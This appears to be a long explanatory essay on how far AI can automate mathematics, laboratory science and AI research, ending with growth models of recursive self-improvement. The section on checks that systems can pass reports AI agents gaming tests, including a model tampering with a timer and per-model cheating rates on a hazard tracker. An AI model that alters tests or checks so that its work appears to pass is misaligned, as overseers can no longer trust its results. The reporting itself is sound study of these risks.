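In another case, a person had the idea and AI models helped to test it. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same general hypothesis without AI. A human expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in the argument.

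Lean has checked only part of the work behind December's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI's lead paper distinguishes exotic spheres from the ordinary one with a tool called Khovanov homology. The Lean proof takes a different route, as GeekRadar explains, and counts monopoles, which are solutions to certain equations from physics. The lead paper's argument could therefore still contain a mistake. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted that the paper built on mathematics Morrison had helped to invent, but noted that this route had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison then published a plan for writing one and invited readers to have their AIs work on it.

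Even a perfect proof checker can't show whether a question was worth asking. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". People had already chosen most of the problems that AI solved in 2026. Relying on people to choose problems may be a deeper reliance than needing them to check answers, but it is hard to tell how long it will last because there is no agreed test for good questions.

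### Checks that a system can pass without doing the job

A verifier checks only what somebody has asked it to check. OpenAI's October release contained 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that came with code and wrote, in a passage quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, though its main Lean theorem was only an intermediate result. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have been misled. The company has since retracted three other papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

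Software developers rely on tests, a weaker kind of verifier. A test runs a program on particular inputs and compares the output with the expected result. This lets an agent write code, run the tests, read the errors and try again hundreds of times while its user is asleep. But a test covers only the inputs somebody thought of, and an agent may be able to alter the test itself. METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make a program faster, had tampered with the timer, so the program got an excellent score without running any faster.

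Some models cheat far more often than others when run as agents. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes 25 scenarios that measure cheating. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Even the lowest rate could be a problem in a long research project. If each of 100 steps had an independent 0.8% chance of involving a cheat, the chance of at least one somewhere would be:

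1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

At 4.1% it would be about 98%. These figures are only a guide, since ordinary work may encourage cheating less than a safety test does, and a second program might catch it. But they explain why a company can automate most of its testing and still want people to look at the results, mainly to judge whether passing the tests meant anything.

### Robots in the laboratory

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5, by then an old model, controlled an automated laboratory. The task was to make protein more cheaply with *cell-free synthesis*, which uses the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones. The model proposed recipes, robots mixed and incubated them, and instruments measured how much protein each one made. The model then used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds the laboratory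 tested more than 36,000 recipes. The best one cut the cost of the protein by 40% compared with the previous best published method.

People still prepared and loaded the chemicals and helped to improve the protocols. Most of that work is manual, and a better robot could take over much of it. The choice of protein made the experiment easy to automate. The protein glows green, so the brightness of a well shows how much of it is there. This gave the laboratory something close to a verifier, and nobody had to interpret anything subtle. The team optimised the recipe for that one protein, and others might need different recipes.

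A more ambitious project had trouble interpreting its results. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, spent 17 days trying to make 58 inorganic materials that computers had predicted. Without human help, robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from X-ray data. The team reported 41 successes. A group of chemists and materials scientists went through the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory hadn't made any new materials. In many cases the software had misidentified a known, disordered material as a new, ordered one.

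That was three years ago, and today's models are much better at analysing data, but they may still depend on procedures that people have written down. Turing Post describes ASI-Bench, a benchmark of 60 research projects in eleven sciences, which gives models either the full procedure, only the name of the method, or only the goal and the data. Scores drop sharply when the written procedure is removed, but little further when the method's name is removed too. The newsletter connects this with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. A good experimenter, for example, can tell from the look of a sample that something has gone wrong, but may never have written down the signs.

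An AI can't read knowledge that nobody has written down, but it might learn it by practice, as people do. An automated laboratory that ran 36,000 reactions for one project would give it plenty of practice. The remaining obstacles would be the cost of building such laboratories and the many experiments that no robot can yet perform.

### Patients, storms and voters

Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, so a superintelligence that designed it instantly would have saved two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine about eleven months later, on 18 December.

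Most of the delay came from testing. In the main trial, half of about 30,000 volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo, and the researchers then had to wait for some of them to fall ill. The final analysis counted 196 cases, 185 of them in the placebo group. Better thinking couldn't have made people catch the virus sooner, but it might have shortened the process in other ways, such as recruiting more volunteers, starting the factories earlier or finding a blood test that predicts protection. Deliberately infecting volunteers would have been faster still, but it also raised an ethical question. In medicine, then, AI needs patients and their permission, and it will probably still need both after it can do without human experimenters.

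Chaotic systems are hard to predict however much anyone knows about them, because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, which is roughly realistic. Measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately would extend the forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more days. The real limit is probably stricter, because errors at the scale of a single cloud grow much faster than errors at the scale of a storm. A superintelligent forecaster would do better than ours, but it couldn't predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year.

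Human lives may be similar. In a study published in 2020, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of facts about each child from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict things such as the child's school grades at fifteen and whether the family would be evicted. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables. This suggests that some of what decides a life isn't in the records. The study can't show that what the teams failed to predict was pure luck, because later methods might do better and 4,000 families is a small sample for learning complicated patterns. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made the broader prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Public forecasting contests can test this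 prediction.

Limits like these apply to everyone, so they don't help people keep up with AI. If nobody can forecast the weather a year ahead, an AI's failure to do so isn't evidence that people are its equals. The limits do make it less likely that an AI could secretly plan years ahead and have everything go as expected.

### What a tenth of the work can hold up

Computer engineers have a formula for what happens when they speed up only part of a job. It is called Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. If a fraction h of the time goes on steps that can't be sped up, and everything else becomes s times faster, then:

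overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a research cycle lasts 100 days and 10 of them are work that only people can do, AI can speed up only the other 90. Making that work ten times faster shortens the cycle to 19 days, a speed-up of about 5.3 times. Making it 100 times faster shortens the cycle to 10.9 days, a speed-up of about 9.2 times. Even an infinitely fast AI can't get the cycle below 10 days, so the tenth of the work that people do limits the speed-up to a factor of ten.

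This is the best mathematical version of the claim that people limit how fast AI can go. But even a tenfold speedup would let a research group do ten years of work in one. Reducing the human share from 10% to 1% would raise the maximum speedup to 100 times, so a company in a hurry has a strong reason to remove people from the cycle, starting with the slowest.

The formula also assumes that the cycle stays the same. A system that chose better experiments might need three cycles where people need nine. If each cycle also ran ten times faster, the system would reach the answer 30 times sooner. A company could also run hundreds of cycles side by side. Each would take just as long, but together they would produce more results each month, as long as there were enough people to run them all.

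There might not be enough experts to review an AI's results. If AI produces ten times as many results and each one still needs an hour of an expert's attention, the experts need ten times as many hours. The human share of the work would then rise, and the queue of results would grow. Eventually a company would have to hire more experts, let results wait, or use results that no one had checked properly.

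### Using results that nobody understands

Theoretical computer scientists have already run into this problem. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 edition because its committee thought AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. No author may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Recent editions had drawn about 800 submissions, but by November 2026 the public list for 2027 showed 1,665, even with the cap.

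The committee introduced the video rule because people can now submit correct and important work that they couldn't explain, and it wants somebody to be able to explain it. Understanding has therefore become a condition that a community chooses to set, and it will slow things down only where people enforce it. A company, for example, can use a new algorithm in its own data centre without having to explain it to anyone.

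The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, think the condition is a good one. They distinguish a *logical* proof, which a machine can check, from an *intelligible* one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can use elsewhere. Proofs used to be both, since nobody could write an enormously complicated one without understanding why it worked, but AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, De Toffoli and Duede called the result an answer and not yet a solution. According to Torres's summary of a later paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one, so someone who studied the written argument would not be studying the one the computer had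 checked.

How much this matters depends on what people want the result for. A few days before the announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem would hardly affect engineers and weather forecasters, because they already know from experience where their methods work. The problem was valuable mainly for the ideas mathematicians would develop while solving it, so an answer without understanding would lose most of its value. Tao worried that an AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

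The Riemann hypothesis is different, because mathematicians have spent decades proving theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then...". One of these concerns a method that tests whether a number n is prime by repeating a simple check with different starting values. If the general form of the hypothesis is true, the method never needs to try starting values above 2(ln n)², which means at most about 106,000 quick checks for a 100-digit number. Since November 2026 this limit has no longer depended on an unproven hypothesis, and nobody had to understand 17 million lines of code to establish it.

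People have long used things they don't understand if the tests are good enough. Surgeons have relied on general anaesthetics since 1846, and researchers still argue about exactly how they work. Some mathematicians now trust a computer's check of a proof more than their own. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because Lean, a proof-checking program, had not yet verified it. Official recognition can take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it requires a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. Anyone can still use the theorem before the prize is awarded.

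Understanding matters more where the tests are poor. An engineer who knows why a bridge stands up can predict how it will behave in winds it hasn't been tested in. Without that knowledge, we know only that the bridge has stood so far. AI will often produce things that pass every test but that no one can explain, and how far to trust them outside the tests will be a matter of judgement.

### Needing help and being outmatched

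Einstein completed general relativity in 1915 with very little data. He knew that Mercury's orbit shifts more than Newton's theory predicts, by 43 seconds of arc (about a hundredth of a degree) per century. He also predicted that the Sun bends starlight, but he could not have tested this by himself. Two British expeditions tested it by photographing stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 1919. Einstein depended on the astronomers for the result, but that does not show that they were better physicists than he was.

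Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued after the Riemann proof that intelligence is no longer what keeps AI from surpassing people in every field. In his view, the remaining obstacles are specialised know-how, engineering pipelines and experiments. He may be too quick to treat mathematics as the highest form of intelligence, since models that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis still miscount objects in pictures. But if he is even roughly right, AI could out-think researchers in a field for some time while still waiting for them to run its experiments.

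The kind of help people give also matters. A technician in a contract laboratory can mix chemicals to order without knowing the purpose of the experiment, so an AI that uses technicians relies on them for manual work and consent. If it also needs an expert to notice that the X-ray software has mistaken an old material for a new one, it relies on the expert's judgement, and in that respect it hasn't outpaced people yet. The A-Lab needed that kind of help in 2023, while the Riemann proof needed very little of it once Alpöge and Claude had finished.

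People can block an AI's experiments by refusing consent, even if the AI is more intelligent than they are. A regulator can refuse a drug trial and a laboratory can turn down an order, whoever designed the experiment. This control works best where an AI needs permission. It needs permission much less often in mathematics and software, and in much of AI research, where the experiments run on computers the developer already owns.

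## How much AI research can AI already do without people?

Human experimenters should be easier to replace in AI research than in almost any other field outside mathematics, because the experiments need only computers, not patients, cells or colliders. In a typical experiment, a researcher changes something in the training program, trains one small model with the change and another without it, and compares their log-perplexity. The experiment runs entirely on chips the company already owns, and the result is a number. Chan and colleagues add two commercial reasons to expect early automation. A company that automated its own research would gain a large advantage over its rivals, and AI companies have unmatched data on their own work. Automating AI research would also matter more than automating other fields, because it could start the self-improvement loop.

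In each cycle of research, somebody chooses a question, designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it, interprets the results and decides what to do next. In late 2026, AI can often write the code and run the experiment with little help. It can also design good experiments if somebody has given it a goal and a way to measure progress. It is much less reliable at choosing the question, interpreting messy results and deciding whether to continue.

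### Writing the code and running the experiment

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure counts lines that went into production and can be traced to Claude. People typed less than the remaining 20%, since ordinary programs that generate code produced some of those lines. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures how much of the thinking Claude did, because an engineer usually decides what the code is for and reviews it.

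Anthropic also gives each new model the same small research task. The model gets a program that trains a small AI model, and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It can rewrite and time the program repeatedly. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These multiples depend on how inefficient the original program was, so they don't show that real training runs are now 52 times faster. But the researcher's figure is for the same program, and the models went from slightly below it to far above it in under a year.

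Running experiments involves a lot of repair work, and AI has taken over much of that too. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that attendance has fallen and that one team has stopped holding the sessions.

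AI still can't fix every fault. GPT-6 Astra failed some of OpenAI's own research debugging tasks, which experienced people could complete in hours or days. A crash is fairly easy to investigate, because rerunning the program shows whether it still crashes. A training run that finishes normally but produces a slightly worse model than it should is much harder to diagnose.

METR estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person. For software tasks, this was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, close to the most that METR could measure with the tasks it had. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving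 rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Tests long enough to challenge the newest models are expensive to build, and people have to spend days on each task to show how long it takes.

### Designing experiments when somebody else keeps score

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. The problem was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI that is cleverer than they are. The strong model learns from the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong. The score shows how much of the strong model's potential survives this poor teaching:

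gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score when taught with correct answers − weak model's score)

The agents recovered 97% of the gap, compared with about 23% for two human researchers who worked for roughly a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with each other, using about $18,000 of compute.

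The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, so the contest wasn't even. But at about $22 an hour, a company could easily afford the extra time. A bigger problem is that the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

A later project had more success with transfer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, the agents had to invent training methods and data that improved several safety benchmarks without much harm to the model's general abilities. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark that the researchers had held back, in long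 test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and giving the agents the human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

That last result suggests that human inspiration adds little to this kind of work. However, the word "well-characterized" in the title is important, because each failure already had public benchmarks, so an agent could try a method, check the score and try another. It could not have done this for a kind of deception that nobody yet knew how to measure.

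An older project, the AI Scientist, automated everything from the idea to the finished paper. In early 2025 a team led by the Japanese company Sakana AI used it to generate machine-learning papers and, with the organisers' consent, submitted three of them to a workshop at a leading conference. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. *Nature* published an account of the system in March 2026. Chan and colleagues call the system an early proof of concept, which seems about right, because workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does, and people had picked the three best papers from a bigger batch.

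### Choosing questions and judging results

Peer review is a poor test of AI research, since reviewers are overworked and often disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduces an alternative called a *shadow evaluation*. An agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper, so it can't have seen the answer during training. The paper's authors, who know firsthand how hard the question was, then grade the agent's work.

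The researchers tried this with two papers under submission to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. They gave leading agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either paper's research question, and the authors clearly rejected both results. A second model in a different setup failed in the same ways.

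Two papers is a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on their own answer may judge a different one too harshly. The agents were also those available by early August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and the two versions of Claude Fable that followed Fable 5. But the contrast with the earlier projects is clear. The agents had the same kind of programming skill in each case, but this time they had no score to improve. Owen (2026) also answers no in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, a new Epoch AI test.

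Researchers call the ability to pick promising ideas *research taste*. In mid-2026, Anthropic still considered it an advantage people have over AI, along with knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

Taste is easier to test on research whose results are already known. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues collected pairs of competing research ideas from published papers, along with results showing which had worked better. They trained a model on thousands of older pairs and asked it to predict the winners of newer ones. On a set of ideas about language models, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for human experts. A model without this training did no better than chance. So a model can learn some kinds of taste from enough past results. It is less clear that this would help it think of ideas unlike the old ones.

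Anthropic tested a smaller kind of judgement, deciding what to do next in the middle of an investigation. It searched real sessions in which researchers worked with Claude on problems such as a training run that kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

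Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher did badly, and it was open about this. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. How they would do on an ordinary day depends on how often researchers make poor choices. If one choice in ten was poor, a model like Mythos Preview would have the better idea this often:

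0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% ≈ 24%

That isn't good enough to put the model in charge, but it makes the model well worth consulting if the researcher can recognise a better idea. This may already be happening in important research. Huxiu reports that one researcher working on the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra credited a key insight to discussions with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Another said an idea for an algorithm worked only after a change Codex suggested.

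### How much of the work needs no supervision

Tests of separate skills don't measure how much real work a company hands over to AI. Anthropic reported, in a figure cited by Chan and colleagues, that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) This is possible, but the data fit a wide range of outcomes. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 100% in November 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points passes 90% around the end of 2026. The share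 could also level off at 40% if the remaining tasks are the ones that need taste.

OpenAI uses a narrower measure. Its system estimates how long each task that a researcher gives an agent would have taken a person, and classifies how the attempt went. According to Huxiu, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March 2026. They needed more help with longer tasks. In figures that OpenAI published in September, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

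Researchers choose the agents' tasks, which could bias these figures either way. They may avoid tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make the agents look better than they are. They may also attempt more ambitious tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the improvement.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a six-phase scheme from Epoch AI that resembles the cycle described above. Every type had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output. Plans are much shorter than the code that carries them out, and researchers may not have asked for many, so the small share doesn't prove that agents are bad at planning. But it is consistent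 with how OpenAI describes its agents. In September, the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

Even Anthropic's figure of 26% is consistent with only a modest speed-up. If AI did that share of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the speed-up under Amdahl's law would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35 times. The real speed-up may be larger because AI also helps people do their remaining work faster, but a company has to measure that effect separately.

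### How much faster AI makes researchers

*Labour uplift* is how many times faster researchers work because of AI. The best way to measure it is a randomised trial, in which people may use AI only for randomly chosen tasks. METR ran one with experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually made them about 20% slower.

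AI has improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is mainly of historical interest, but the gap between what people felt and what happened is still a good reason to distrust surveys. METR began a second trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many programmers were no longer willing to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks that gained most from AI, and it probably understated the uplift. METR also had trouble timing people who had several agents working at once.

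METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. The pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier. Everyone had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times faster. This is a large gain for four months, but because the pilot compared two models, it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. The task also had a clear score, and AI does best on tasks of that kind.

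Most other evidence comes from asking people. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. But when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers could be honest, because a programmer who uses AI to build ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times faster at making charts, even if only two of them were worth having. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

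Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded most low-value extra work, such as unnecessary charts. Anthropic still thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is also sceptical of the estimate and calls for better measurements inside companies.

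METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic had used that survey to argue the opposite point, that Claude Opus 4.6 was nowhere near automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". An AI company may want to look safe in one document and impressive in another, and it could use a survey with these flaws to support either impression.

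Some of the uncertainty can be avoided by counting output instead of asking about it. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI agents. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a standard formula from economics to estimate the uplift this implies. If half of a researcher's time used to go on code and half on everything else, and AI helps only with the code, then:

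uplift = 8^½ × 1^½ ≈ 2.8

Kwa's estimate uses square roots because code and other work depend on each other, so eight times as much code without any more thinking produces less than eight times as much research. The estimate hardly changes if code and thinking are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other. It depends more on the value of the code. AI tends to write longer programs than people do, and it makes programs so easy to produce that people ask for ones they barely need. If the new code is one and a half times as wordy and half of it is nearly worthless, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 2.7 and the uplift to about 1.6. Kwa thinks the uplift is probably above 2, but some colleagues at METR disagree.

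Together, these studies make an uplift of 1.5 to 3 times at the leading companies more plausible than the 4 times that Anthropic's staff reported, at least for the first half of 2026. Newer models will have raised the uplift since then. The pace of AI progress won't have risen by the same factor, because it also depends on compute. A Redwood Research author guesses that researchers would have to work about 5 times faster to double that pace. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its overall progress.

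### What is left for people

People still choose most of the questions, decide which results to trust, and approve the large training runs. They also turn vague concerns into scores. Before the agents in the two Anthropic projects could start work, somebody had to decide how to measure "good supervision" or "less deception". The agents beat the experts once they had such a measure, but made almost no progress in the shadow evaluations, where they had none.

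Code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than engineers can check it, so another copy of Claude now reads every change first. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is impressive, since good engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them.

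Whether people will keep the job of judging research is harder to predict, because the evidence on research taste conflicts. Models improved quickly at choosing the next step in an investigation, but agents given a whole open-ended question made no substantial progress. One likely reason is that feedback on single steps is faster and more plentiful. A wrong turn in a debugging session shows up within hours, and a company has records of thousands of such sessions to train on. It may take a year to find out whether a research proposal was good, and there are far fewer proposals. If that is right, AI will take over decisions with quick feedback before those with slow feedback. The need for human judgment seems likely to keep shrinking, though the last of it could take a long time to disappear.

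Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research a lot even if it never becomes good at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. It reasons that big ideas such as the *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic has an interest in believing this, but it fairly describes much of the field's recent history.

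Poor judgement about which ideas to test also matters less when experiments are cheap. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in twenty of an AI's. The AI then needs four times as many experiments for each success. A company can afford the extra experiments if each takes ten minutes on a single chip, but if each takes a thousand chips for a week, the researcher's judgement saves a great deal of money.

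## Would shortages of compute or data stop AI from improving itself?

If AI overcame its poor judgement and took over all of a company's research, the company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. But they would all have to share its existing chips and learn from much the same data, and each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Economists have a standard equation for the simplest version of this problem, and most of the serious objections concern factors it leaves out.

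### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues describe the growth of AI software with an equation that economists first used for technology in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of the software, or roughly how much an AI can do with a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises over time, t. E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

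growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate halves every time the software doubles in quality. Similarly, agriculture, drug development and computer hardware have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress.

Full automation changes where the researchers come from. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this gives:

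growth rate = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Better software now raises the growth rate by supplying more researchers and lowers it by using up the easier ideas. Economists compare the strengths of these two effects with the ratio r = λ/β, called the *returns to research effort*. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on how fast software improvements have recently been making training more efficient. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the time this takes is:

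4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's progress at the old pace would take about five weeks, and the software would be about 500 times better than at the start.

The value of λ looks high. Economists usually assume that λ can't exceed 1, because two researchers working at the same time shouldn't get more than twice as much done as one. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r at 1.39 lengthens the 17 months to about 23, which is still very fast.

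The result is far more sensitive to r. At r = 1, nine doublings take about 40 months. If λ were 0.71 and β stayed the same, r would be about 0.7 and nine doublings would take about nine years. Automation might still cause a big jump at first, when millions of AI researchers joined a few thousand people, but progress would then slow down.

### Estimating r

Chan and colleagues took their values of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compared the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency in three fields of AI. It used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. If software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles, r is 1, and if efficiency quadruples, r is 2.

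Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. In the other two fields, computer vision and reinforcement learning, the intervals start below 1 (one of them at 0.38) and end above 2, so they are consistent with both an explosion and progress fizzling out fairly quickly.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on counting papers. Since late 2022, OpenAI's staff had been growing about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software had been tripling. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. Compute accounts for roughly two-thirds of what a company spends on research, so it gets two-thirds of the weight:

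r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is almost exactly on the threshold, so small errors in the data would change the answer, and the errors are probably large. OpenAI borrows ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including universities would raise r. But the companies were adding compute throughout the period, and some of the gains credited to better software may have needed that extra compute. Correcting for this would lower r.

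It is also unclear whether A measures the right thing. An explosion in the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently a company can run a model, but the available estimates measure how efficiently it can train one. It is even harder to account for how clever the models are, which matters because, as Ho and Whitfill point out, infinite copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would hardly change the world. They think we would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of the same data.

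### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

The growth equation has no term for the compute that experiments use. Leaving it out is reasonable only if researchers and compute are *substitutes*, meaning that more of one can make up for less of the other. Machines and labourers are substitutes for digging a trench, because a builder can use a few machines or a lot of people with spades. Taxis and drivers are *complements*, because a firm with ten taxis gains nothing from hiring a thousandth driver.

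A shortage of compute may or may not stop AI from improving itself. Good researchers can save compute by choosing their experiments carefully and learning more from small ones. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers eventually have to test it in a large model, which takes more compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper and researchers became more expensive. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee, and they did. Whitfill and Wu estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), at 2.58. A value above 1 means the two are substitutes, so this result would allow an intelligence explosion on a fixed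 stock of chips if r were high enough.

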